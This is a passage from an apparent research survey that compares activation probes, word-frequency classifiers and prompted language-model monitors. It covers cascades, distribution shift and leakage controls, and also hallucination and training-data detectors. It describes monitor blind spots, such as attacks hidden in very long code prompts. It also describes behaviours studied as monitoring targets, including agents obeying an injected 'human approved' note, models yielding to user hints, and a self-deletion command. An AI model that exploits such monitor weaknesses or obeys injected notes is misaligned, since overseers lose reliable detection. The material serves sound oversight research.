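When positives are rare, a strict first stage forwards few items, so the second stage needs little compute. In the earlier example, the probe would forward 10,089 of a million items, which works out to about 0.01 units of compute per item across the full million. Suppose the second monitor also has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the probe's. It would then confirm 81 of the 90 true flags and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. Nearly half of the final flags would be correct, compared with fewer than one in a hundred with the probe alone. The improvement will be smaller if the same harmless conversations tend to mislead both monitors.

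All three studies found that two-stage systems save money. Cunningham and colleagues cut costs more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance by running a probe or the hybrid before their strongest classifier. Some combinations even slightly outperformed the strongest classifier alone, probably because the first stage removed some of that classifier's false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues calculated costs from harmless examples only, since harmful requests make up a negligible share of real traffic.

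McKenzie and colleagues matched the performance of a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor while running it on only 40% of items. They forwarded the items with scores closest to the median and averaged the two monitors' scores. This forwarding rule suits a test set where half the items are positive, because the uncertain cases lie near the median. In traffic with one positive in 10,000, the median item is a harmless conversation, so the rule would run the fine-tuned monitor on conversations that hardly need checking. McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend the rule for deployment.

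Kramár and colleagues report that combining a probe with Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, and the paper gives the share of inputs forwarded to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The researchers plotted the trade-off between error and cost by trying different thresholds on the test data. They argue that this is harmless because they varied only one parameter, but the lowest point on the curve is likely to be somewhat optimistic.

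### Testing on unfamiliar data

A trained monitor can do well on data like its training set and fail on real traffic. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes without long prompts, then tested them on prompts that hid an attack in large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed (%) | False alarms on long harmless prompts (%) |
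|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention-pooled probe | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| Selected probe | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention-pooled probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.4 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1 | 0.7 |

The first probe fails because it averages over all tokens, so a short request hardly affects the score of a very long prompt. The third takes a moving average along the text and keeps the highest value. It finds almost every attack, but a long text gives it many more chances to exceed the threshold by accident. The selected probe computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. It misses few attacks and causes few false alarms. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

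The language models also performed worse under this shift. Flash Lite missed more than half of the long attacks but only 11.4% of the short ones. A test on short prompts alone would have greatly overestimated the performance of both Flash Lite and the ordinary attention-pooled probe.

The linear probes in the cyberattack tests may have been weakened by training settings chosen for much larger probes. Kramár and colleagues give those settings as the reason their linear probe did poorly in a separate test on public datasets, where its median AUROC was 0.814, compared with 0.944 for a logistic regression tuned by Kantamneni and colleagues.

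A few labelled examples from the new setting can improve probes considerably. McKenzie and colleagues improved theirs by adding just 32 examples from the test datasets, drawn from a portion not used for testing. With more examples, the probes overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter monitor. The researchers did not give the fine-tuned monitors the same examples, so the result does not show that probes make better use of them than fine-tuned monitors would.

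This may also explain why Tillman and Mossing found that some probes beat prompting without this extra step. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the earlier study's training and test data differed less, and that their own prompted baseline was better optimised.

### Nine tasks for reading chains of thought

In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine tasks for methods that analyse a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. They wanted tasks that a language model could not solve by reading the text alone. One task is to predict whether Qwen3-32B, an open model, will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Others are to detect whether a user's opinion influenced the model's answer, and whether a chain of thought is unusually long for the question.

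To label the test examples for the first task, the researchers cut off each chain of thought partway through and had Qwen continue it 50 times. They kept only cases in which at least 45 continuations agreed on whether the reasoning would end soon. Longer chains are more likely to be near their end, so the researchers also balanced the two classes by length to prevent a method from succeeding just by counting words.

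One study compared three kinds of probe and a word-frequency classifier with prompted GPT-5.2 monitors. The word-frequency classifier counts how often each word appears in a text, gives less weight to words that are common across all texts, and fits a logistic regression to the weighted counts. Some monitors received only a description of the task, while others also received a few labelled examples.

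Most tasks have one test set that resembles the training data and another that differs from it. Two tasks instead use a single test set of mathematical and logic puzzles, and the researchers train the methods either on similar puzzles or on other subjects. They keep the tuned thresholds fixed when the test data differs from the training data.

On six of the nine tasks, the best probe or word-frequency classifier outperformed the best language-model monitor. All four trained methods also scored higher on average than the monitors under shift on the seven main tasks, although Ivanova and colleagues warn that seven tasks are a small sample.

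The shift can reverse a ranking, as in a task where the user mentions that "a Stanford professor" favours a certain answer. The monitor has to judge whether Qwen followed the hint or reached the answer independently. The scores below combine the detection rate with the share of negatives left unflagged, and guessing would score 0.25.

| Method | Similar questions | Physical common-sense questions |
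|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention-pooled probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Probes sometimes generalize worse than monitors when the data shifts. In predicting Qwen's stated confidence, probes and the word-frequency classifier scored highest on data like their training data, but their scores fell almost to zero on different data, while the monitors' scores fell less. Monitors were also better at judging whether a chain of thought was unusually long, perhaps because a language model can estimate how much reasoning a question should need.

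Some tasks still have shortcuts. On the task about a user's opinion, a baseline that measured only Qwen's uncertainty about its answer reached an AUROC of 0.83 under shift, so a method could score well by detecting uncertainty instead of flattery.

### Whether the prompted monitors had equal tuning

In Ivanova and colleagues' comparison, the prompted monitors had much less tuning than the probes. Each probe had a 50-trial search on every task, while the monitors had several rounds of prompt revision with a single model at medium reasoning effort. The trained methods also had far more labelled data. To predict whether the model Gemma would use a command to delete itself, they had 3,726 training examples in one setting and 5,696 in the other, while the monitors' prompts included a handful.

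The word-frequency classifier uses the same text as the monitors, so access to activations cannot explain its successes. Task-specific training probably also explains part of the probes' lead.

Thresholds explain some of the difference. On the self-deletion task, monitors that gave confidence scores had an AUROC similar to the probes' but did worse once a threshold turned those scores into decisions. Better calibration might close that gap, but it would not be enough for predicting when Qwen will stop reasoning. On that task, monitors that gave yes-or-no verdicts answered "yes" almost every time, although half the cases were negative. Confidence scores had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.62 even on familiar data, while every probe exceeded 0.90 under distribution shift. Ivanova and colleagues do not claim that a better prompt or model would also fail.

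The amount of work put into prompts varied across the other studies. McKenzie and colleagues chose among four templates using data from four of their six test sources, and found that the choice could matter greatly for small models. Kramár and colleagues tried nine prompts in total and found none that beat the original on both missed attacks and false alarms, so better prompts alone probably would not have improved their monitors much. Cunningham and colleagues used a single prompt for their prompted baseline, but their main comparison was with fine-tuned classifiers.

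A more equal version of Ivanova and colleagues' test would give the monitor as many trials as the probe, with an automated search trying 50 prompts for each task and choosing among them on the validation data. On the self-deletion task, this would take only 50 × 52 = 2,600 calls to GPT-5.2 with the larger of the two validation sets. But that set has just 26 positives, so a measured detection rate could have a standard error of almost 10 percentage points, and the search might pick a prompt that did well by chance. The task about a user's opinion has 1,408 validation examples, enough for a more reliable choice, but the search would need 70,400 calls, making the monitor's trials much more expensive than the probe's.

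## Testing what a monitor gains from a model's internal computations

A probe can beat a language-model monitor because it had more labelled data or a better threshold. Even when the comparison is fair, the probe may be using only information that is also in the text, because activations also encode the words the model has read. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors benefit from the computations that produced a behaviour in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They kept the monitored model and the monitor's design fixed, and changed only the context in which the model processed the conversation.

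### Did the hint change the answer?

In the main task, a model reads an anecdote from an online forum and answers A if its author is in the wrong or B if not. It answers once with a neutral prompt and once with a hint, such as a user's remark that the author is probably in the wrong. Let q_c be the answer without the hint, q the answer with it, and q* the answer the hint favours. The label the monitor has to predict is

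y = 1 if q = q* and q_c ≠ q*,
y = 0 if q = q* and q_c = q*.

Oldfield and colleagues kept only the examples in which the model gave the hinted answer, so the monitor has to work out whether the model would have given that answer without the hint. The models answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so the monitor cannot look for an explanation in the text.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, used nearly the same label without this filter. Flagging every answer that matches the hint could then serve as a simple baseline. This baseline did worse as the models came to rely on hints more, because it also flagged the answers they would have given anyway. Probes on the answer's activations were the most consistent monitors in that study.

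In Oldfield and colleagues' second task, an agent reviews a proposed change to a program. The tool that fetches the code also returns an injected note, which claims that a human has approved the change and tells the agent to accept it. The monitor has to judge whether the agent would have rejected the change without the note.

### One monitor, four contexts

The monitor is a set of LoRA matrices, or adapters, added to the monitored model itself. It works in three steps:

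1. The model processes the conversation with the adapters off and stores its intermediate results.
2. A new user message asks whether the answer would have changed without the hint.
3. The adapters switch on at a special token in that message, and the model answers yes or no using the stored results.

For an input vector h at token t, an adapted part of the model computes

h′ = (W + m_t (α/R) BA) h,

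where W holds the model's frozen weights, B and A are the trained matrices, R is their rank and α is a scaling constant. The switch m_t is 0 before the special token and 1 from there on, so the adapters cannot alter the computations they are supposed to read.

Oldfield and colleagues trained one monitor on the original context and three on altered versions of it.

| Version | What stays the same | What changes |
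|---|---|---|
| Original | Everything | Nothing |
| Paraphrased | Meaning and chat format | Wording |
| Serialised | Wording | The whole exchange becomes one user message |
| System prompt | Wording and chat format | An added instruction describes the exchange as a replay |

Every monitor has the same training settings and predicts the label from the original run. If a monitor trained on a replay does as well as the one trained on the original, it does not need the exact computations that produced the behaviour. That result would not show that text alone is enough, because the replays still supply activations from the same model.

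### Checking that the monitor can read activations

If all four monitors had performed equally well, the reason might have been that the adapters could not read anything beyond the text. Oldfield and colleagues ruled this out with a positive control, a test with a signal that a working monitor should find. They added a fixed random vector to the activations of Qwen3-14B, with a randomly chosen sign, and trained the monitor to report the sign. The monitors succeeded even though the text contained no information about the sign.

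This shows that the adapters can detect a signal present only in activations. They may still miss some natural signals, since the researchers inserted the same vector at the same position each time and controlled its strength.

Retraining a probe on shuffled labels is a negative control that can expose a faulty evaluation pipeline. *The Model's Tell* (2026) did this with probes that detect attempts to extract confidential context. The retrained probes' AUROC stayed near 0.50, or chance, which is good evidence against such a fault. But shuffling also breaks any link between the labels and the wording of the prompts, so a probe that had relied entirely on a telltale phrase would also fall to chance. The control therefore cannot show that a probe detects the intended behaviour.

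### A small average advantage

The table gives the mean AUROC on the forum task over five seeds. The first row is the model's own answer to the monitoring question without training, and the second is a simple baseline explained below.

| Monitor | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
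| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Serialised | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| System prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Lead over the best replay | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

The original context always scores highest, but by at most 0.014. Scores this close to 1 leave little room for improvement, and for Qwen3-14B a lead of 0.010 means about a fifth fewer ranking errors. The 95% confidence interval for the lead excludes zero for every model except Gemma-4-12B. However, each seed reshuffled the same pool of examples into new training and test sets, so the five results are not independent and the intervals may be too narrow.

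The larger gap for the paraphrased version is harder to interpret. Rewording the anecdote changed the label for 13% to 17% of the test examples, because it changed the model's answer without the hint. The paraphrased monitor therefore lacked both the original words and the original computations, and either loss could have lowered its score.

The other two replays keep the same words, so wording cannot explain why they do worse. The serialised version has an unusual format, which might make it harder to learn from. The system-prompt version is the closest match, but it adds an instruction that could affect how the model processes everything after it. To help separate these explanations, researchers could reverse the roles by collecting the labels from runs with the added instruction and testing whether a monitor trained on those runs beats one trained on runs without it.

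### The answer margin

The second row of the table uses a single number from the original run. The answer margin is

log p(other answer) − log p(hinted answer).

If the model gave the hinted answer with probability 0.55, the margin is ln(0.45/0.55), or −0.20. If the probability was 0.99, the margin is −4.6. In the first case, the model was nearly undecided, so the hint is more likely to have changed its answer.

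A little algebra shows why this works so well. Let the margin m be the log-odds of the hinted answer when the hint is present, and let δ be the amount the hint added. Without the hint the margin would be m − δ, so the hint changed the answer whenever m was smaller than δ. If δ were the same for every example, ranking examples by m would give an AUROC of 1. The baseline makes mistakes because δ varies between examples.

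Its AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 makes the trained monitors much less impressive. A paper that reported an activation monitor's 0.96 and compared it only with the untrained model's 0.64 would suggest that training helps a great deal, even though a single subtraction achieves most of the improvement.

The baseline does not always work. On the code-review task with Qwen3-14B, it reached only 0.56, while the monitor trained on the original context reached 0.94. With Gemma-4-12B, the baseline reached 0.82 and the monitor 0.80, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero. The injected note may have affected Qwen's decisions less consistently than Gemma's. A margin is also easy to define only when there are two possible answers, and a long agent run has no obvious equivalent.

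### Examples that change under paraphrase

Oldfield and colleagues next tested the trained monitors on the examples whose label changed under paraphrase. On these examples, the model follows the hint under both wordings, but without the hint it gives a different answer to each. These are probably close calls, and every monitor did worse on them. The answer margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the other examples. The monitor trained on original computations had the highest mean for all four models, and its lead was often much larger than in the full test set.

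The overall AUROC hides this because it averages over all pairs of one positive and one negative example. For Qwen3-14B, 172 of about 985 test examples changed label. If they were spread evenly between positives and negatives, only about 3% of pairs would contain two of these examples. Improving the AUROC within this group by 0.05 would raise the overall AUROC by 0.0015 if the rankings of all other pairs stayed the same.

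The subset helps show where original activations help, but it is poorly suited to estimating how much they would help in normal use. It contains only cases in which the paraphrase gives the wrong label, which puts a monitor that relies on the meaning shared by both wordings at a disadvantage.

Filtering the examples also makes the average result harder to interpret. To give every monitor the same data, Oldfield and colleagues kept only examples in which the model also followed the hint after paraphrasing. This removes some cases that are sensitive to wording. The original computations may be most useful in those cases, so the average could understate their value. The test also excludes runs in which the model ignored the hint, which a deployed monitor would encounter.

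Oldfield and colleagues describe their code-review task as a toy. The agent retrieves once and makes one accept-or-reject decision, on code samples shorter than 2,048 tokens, and every injection uses the same note. The two larger models accepted almost everything or rejected almost everything, so only the two smaller ones have results. For both, the original context scored about 0.01 higher than the best replay. These results are weak evidence about agents that take hundreds of steps.

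In another test on the forum task, monitors read Qwen3-14B's run without the hint and predicted whether adding the hint would change the answer. The original computations helped here too, so their advantage does not depend on seeing the model respond to the hint. The experiment cannot show what causes the advantage.

### Replacing the model's activations with another model's

A stricter control uses activations from a different model. If those predict the target model's behaviour equally well, the signal probably comes from the question rather than the target model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Masked by Consensus* when predicting whether a model would answer a question correctly. They trained some linear probes on the target model's activations as it read the question, and others on different models' activations for the same question.

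On the full test sets, the target's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But models of similar size were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe that detects whether Llama will succeed usually predicts whether Qwen will too. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. They did not retrain the probes on this subset, because the two models' labels are opposites there and a probe trained on them could succeed by reversing the other model's signal.

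The table shows the difference in AUROC between the target's own activations and the best alternative from another model, averaged over layers.

| Target model | Trivia, all questions | Trivia, models disagree | Mathematics, models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

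Ashuach and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge about factual questions, meaning internal information about their own success that outside observers lack. They suggest that this knowledge reflects whether the model retrieved the fact, which differs between models, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem than on the model.

There is fairly good evidence that this information exists, but the subset exaggerates its practical value. On these questions, any signal in the other model's activations that tracks that model's own success leads to the wrong prediction about the target. In ordinary use, the same signal would usually help.

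Another control replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns. Probes on the target's activations for these lists kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. Much of the signal therefore comes from the topic, although a topic's familiarity may vary between models.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that cross-model comparisons can favor a model trained to explain its own activations, even if it has no special capacity for introspection. That model already works in the right internal representation, while another model must first learn to translate it. Ashuach and colleagues partly avoid this problem by fitting a new probe to each model's activations, and Oldfield and colleagues avoid it by using one model throughout.

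### When the prompt gives away the label

A probe's performance sometimes comes entirely from the text. Researchers have trained probes to detect whether a model is being evaluated, usually by contrasting benchmark questions with ordinary user messages, which differ in layout as well as purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated layout from purpose by rewriting user messages as benchmark-style questions and using the opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as conversational test items. Devbunova also matched the lengths of the original benchmark and user prompts and removed answers that the rewriting accidentally introduced.

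The table shows the percentage of prompts that probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified as evaluation.

| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Conversational test items | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User messages | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The first probe had learned to recognise the benchmark layout. Rewriting user messages in a formal tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was not relying on formal language.

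It is less clear what the second probe learned. Its test items came from the same sources as its training data, and all the conversational ones came from one dataset, so the probe may have recognised that dataset. It also classified every prompt from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as ordinary use. Devbunova's experiment is strong evidence against the usual training method, but it does not show that the improved probe detects evaluation in general.

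A more direct way to prevent leakage is to make the visible output identical across models. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines models with a hidden concept and a second model trained to answer questions about their activations. In one test, the user asks for a hint about the secret word, but the researchers force every model to give the same neutral reply. Any information about the concept must then come from the activations. The test does not show whether the model would have used the concept in its behaviour.

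### Giving the text to a baseline

Researchers can also test how well a monitor does with the text alone. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) examined methods in which one language model describes another's activations in words. On six sets of factual questions, the better of two methods averaged 0.64 with Llama, the same as a Llama model that saw only the text. With Ministral, the text-only baseline scored higher, 0.68 to 0.61. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations. Answers based on the reconstruction matched the better method on some question sets, so the describing model could succeed by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge.

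A text baseline has to see the same text as the probe. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares activation probes with a word-frequency classifier trained on the prompt. The probes do modestly better than the classifier before the model reasons and substantially better afterwards. This suggests that information about the decision develops during reasoning. But the classifier never saw the written reasoning, so the result does not suggest that the information is missing from it. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) matches the inputs more closely by ending the text at the character where the activation was taken. It rightly claims only that a winning probe has beaten the text representations tested. A better method of reading the text might still match the probe.

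A test can also find no gain from access to internal computations. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) asked a language model to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. The predictor saw the transcript and, in some conditions, could use one of three tools that describe activations. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models tested. The result held with predictors from three developers and after considerable work on the prompts and settings.

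This does not contradict Oldfield and colleagues' finding, because they trained their monitors on thousands of labelled examples of one behaviour, while Karvonen and colleagues tested general-purpose tools on many behaviours. One tool's descriptions explicitly identified the edited feature as causing the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed it. The same kinds of tools have helped in earlier tests where researchers trained a model to hide a behaviour. The activations may therefore contain useful information that these tools fail to express. Comparing the tools with a transcript-only baseline cannot show whether the information is absent or the tools failed to express it.

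## Hallucination and training-data detectors against trivial baselines

A baseline can be much simpler than a second model that reads the text. Researchers have used answer length as a baseline for hallucination detectors, and the dates in a document as a baseline for detectors meant to tell whether a text was in a model's training data.

### Two ways to label a wrong answer

Researchers usually test hallucination detectors on questions with known answers. The model answers each question, the detector scores the answer, and a program labels it right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. Errors in these labels can favour a detector that makes the same errors.

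*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares two kinds of label. The first uses ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap designed for summaries. If the answer has n words, the reference has m, and the longest sequence of words they share in the same order has length L, then

ROUGE-L = 2L / (n + m).

Following earlier work, the researchers labelled every answer that scored below 0.3 a hallucination. Applying the formula to three of the paper's examples shows how this can mislabel answers.

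| Reference | Model's answer | ROUGE-L | Label | Actually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." | 0.15 | Hallucination | Right |
| Relief (on a topographic map) | Elevation | 0 | Hallucination | Right |
| 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.50 | Correct | Wrong |

The first kind of error is the most common. When the reference is a single word, any answer of more than five words scores below 0.3, even if it contains that word.

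For the second kind of label, GPT-4o-mini reads the question, the reference and the answer, and returns "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse". The two kinds of label can differ widely. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, Mistral-7B answered 7.8% of questions correctly by the ROUGE labels and 39.0% by the judge's. The gap almost closes when answers are short. For example, with five worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.1% by ROUGE and 29.2% by the judge.

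Three volunteers labelled 200 of Mistral's answers, a sample with many cases in which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. The paper reports rates, which these counts reproduce:

| Volunteers' verdict | Answers | Flagged by the judge | Flagged by ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 70 | 67 | 67 |
| Correct | 130 | 24 | 100 |

The judge agreed with the volunteers on 173 answers, while ROUGE agreed with them on only 97. The figures show that ROUGE raises many false alarms, although one passage in the paper claims the opposite problem, that it misses many hallucinations. ROUGE would probably do better on a random sample, because this one contains so many disputed answers.

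The judge's labels are better but still far from perfect, since the judge also flagged 24 correct answers as hallucinations. (Similar errors affect attack success rates.) Both labeling methods count refusals as hallucinations, although a model that admits it does not know has made nothing up.

The fixed threshold may cause much of ROUGE's poor performance. As a continuous score, ROUGE separated answers the judge called right from those it called wrong with an AUROC of 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral. That was better than the four other automatic measures tested without worked examples.

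### How the labels change the ranking

The researchers tested six detectors. Perplexity is high when the model assigned low probabilities to the words of its own answer. Semantic entropy uses ten sampled answers, grouped by meaning, and equals

−Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability of group c. It is zero if all ten answers mean the same thing. Length-normalised entropy also uses several samples but works with token probabilities, without grouping by meaning. The other three, EigenScore, LogDet and effective rank, measure how widely the model's activations spread.

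The table gives AUROCs without worked examples, averaged over three sets of questions.

| Score | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
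| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

With ROUGE labels, answer length beat all six detectors on both models. ROUGE penalises long answers, so a detector can score well by measuring length. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. Effective rank, which the researchers had adapted as a detector, was the best of the six on Llama with ROUGE labels but fourth with the judge's labels. They now present it as an example of how ROUGE can mislead people who develop detectors.

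The paper's headline performance drop of up to 45.9% is for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is the difference divided by the lower score. Dividing by the original score, as is usual, gives 31%. But perplexity lost about three-quarters of its advantage over chance.

Some detectors improved with better labels. On Llama, perplexity and semantic entropy improved slightly, and length-normalised entropy improved by 0.07. The labels therefore affect the detectors' ranking more consistently than they affect overall performance.

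### Whether length beats the detectors

The researchers claim that answer length often performs as well as or better than more sophisticated methods. They tested this using judge labels and prompts with worked examples, a setting where answers are shorter. They also tested two length scores computed from several sampled answers.

| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
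| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| LogDet | 0.648 | 0.641 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of length | 0.751 | 0.610 |

On Llama, the length of one answer beats only LogDet and trails perplexity by 0.113. On Mistral, answer length beats three detectors, including perplexity, and nearly ties with EigenScore and effective rank. The claim holds for some detectors but not for the best one on either model.

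The multi-sample length scores come closer. Variation in length reaches 0.751 on Llama, above EigenScore, and average length reaches 0.713 on Mistral, above everything except semantic entropy. But variation in length is the worst of the nine scores on Mistral, so a user would have to know in advance which length score to choose. These scores also take about as much compute as semantic entropy, since all of them need several answers to each question. Semantic entropy beats the best length score on both models by about 0.02. The paper reports a single run without confidence intervals, so this gap is only modest evidence of an advantage.

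Length may perform well partly because refusals are counted as hallucinations. In this setting, Llama refused 924 of the 4,150 questions from SQuAD, one of the three sets. A refusal is usually longer than a one-word answer, so length could help identify refusals without detecting any invented facts. Repeating the comparison without refusals would show how much this matters.

### What a detector adds to length

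A detector and a length score can have the same AUROC while catching different errors. A better test is to fit one classifier on length alone and another on length plus the detector's score, then report

gain = AUROC(length + detector) − AUROC(length).

In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) asked six models three types of question about 856 chest X-rays and used a keyword program to check the 15,408 answers against findings from radiologists' reports. Answer length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's stated confidence, question type and case complexity raised the AUROC to 0.858.

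It is unclear which answers went into that baseline. Elsewhere, Wang and Li report an AUROC of 0.782 for length over all answers. A logistic regression on length alone can't rank answers better than length itself does, so the 0.843 probably comes from a different set of answers, perhaps those with a readable confidence figure.

They also measured how well length predicts hallucination within each type of question. The average lengths and hallucination rates below are for the five models that write free text.

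| Question | Average length in characters | Hallucination rate | AUROC of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a certain finding present? | 299 | 34% | 0.449 |
| Describe all findings | 1,515 | 89% | 0.645 |
| Give a differential diagnosis | 1,876 | 98% | 0.789 |

Diagnoses are longer and more often wrong than yes-or-no answers, so answer length predicts errors well overall partly because it indicates which kind of question the model was answering. On the yes-or-no questions alone, length does slightly worse than chance.

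Even the 0.789 may mostly reflect a difference between models. The sixth model, BiomedCLIP, picks findings from a fixed list. Its answers to the diagnosis question average 128 characters, while every other model averages at least 1,399. It also produced about two-thirds of the hallucination-free answers to that question. Even if length could not distinguish a model's hallucinated diagnoses from its hallucination-free ones, the contrast between BiomedCLIP and the rest would still produce an AUROC of about 0.77. Testing whether length itself predicts hallucinations requires comparing answers from one model to one type of question.

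Another approach is to compare detectors on texts of similar length. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) built a detector to catch agents filling in details the user never gave, such as the date of a flight. It adds LoRA matrices to the agent's model and reads the model's internal states while the agent writes a command to a tool. They compared it with a separate language model of similar size that reads only the text and was trained on the same 16,000 examples. The table splits the test commands into four equal groups by length.

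| Characters | Share hallucinated | Internal detector | External model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–89 | 45% | 0.966 | 0.894 |
| 90–127 | 61% | 0.965 | 0.926 |
| 128–173 | 58% | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| 174 or more | 70% | 0.955 | 0.903 |

The internal detector leads in every length band, so its overall lead does not depend on sorting long commands from short ones. But each band has only about 76 commands, and the 0.012 lead in the third band could easily be noise. The last band is also wide, running up to 853 characters, so length could still affect the results within it.

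Vijayvargiya and Lokesh do not give a score for length alone, but the shares in the table imply an AUROC of roughly 0.59, so length is a weak shortcut here. They tested a different trivial baseline, which checks whether the value in the command appears in the conversation. It reached 0.670, above semantic entropy at 0.639 but far below the internal detector's 0.966 on the full test set.

### Detecting training data by its date

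Authors want to know whether companies trained models on their books, and evaluators want to know whether benchmark questions leaked into the training data. Detectors that try to answer these questions are called membership inference attacks. Many compute the model's loss on a text, which is low when the model assigns high probabilities to the text's words. A model tends to have a lower loss on text it has trained on, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was in the training set.

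To test a detector, researchers need known members and non-members of the training data. Developers often keep this data secret, so researchers commonly use texts written after it was collected as non-members. The WikiMIA dataset, for example, takes members from Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and non-members from after the start of 2023.

A detector can therefore correctly classify a page that mentions an event in 2023 as a non-member without using the model. It can also pick up the date difference through the model's loss, which may be higher on recent events than on older ones even if the model trained on neither page.

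Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested how well such shortcuts work, using baselines that rely only on the text and not on the model. At a 5% false-alarm rate on WikiMIA, the best published detector caught 43.2% of members, a rule based on the latest date in each text caught 52.3%, and a classifier based on word counts caught 94.7%.

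They found similar results on seven more datasets. In the table, percentages are detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate, except for WikiMIA, and decimals are AUROCs.

| Dataset | Best published detector | Blind baseline | What the baseline used |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 43.2% | 94.7% | Word counts |
| BookMIA | 0.880 | 0.914 | Word counts |
| Temporal Wiki | 0.796 | 0.799 | Telltale phrases |
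| Temporal arXiv | 0.745 | 0.753 | Word counts |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one later month | 5.9% | 10.6% | Years of cited papers |
| arXiv papers, adjacent months | 2.5% | 2.7% | Telltale words |
| LAION-MI (captioned images) | 2.5% | 8.9% | Character sequences in captions |
| Project Gutenberg books | 18.8% | 55.1% | Text and formatting at the start of the file |

The researchers behind several of these datasets had tried to avoid the problem. One group compared arXiv papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. But OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and March papers were about 25 times as likely as February papers to contain either "GPT-4" or a label used in submissions to a computer-vision conference with a March deadline. Another group matched Project Gutenberg books by publication year, but the website had changed the format of its prefaces, so files added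 later contained links ending in ".html" instead of ".htm". The LAION-MI non-members had machine-translated captions, which lacked the stray Cyrillic letters and special spaces found in some members' captions.

Blind baselines beat the detectors on all eight datasets, as the title claims, but some of the wins are fragile. Three of the margins are below one point. On BookMIA, the baseline's AUROC fell to 0.803, below the best detector's, when Das and colleagues kept authors from appearing in both its training and test sets. On Project Gutenberg, the baseline identified 16.6% of members when it used only the text of the books, slightly fewer than the best detector. The baseline classifiers were also trained on labelled members and non-members, an advantage that a detector based only on the model's loss does not have.

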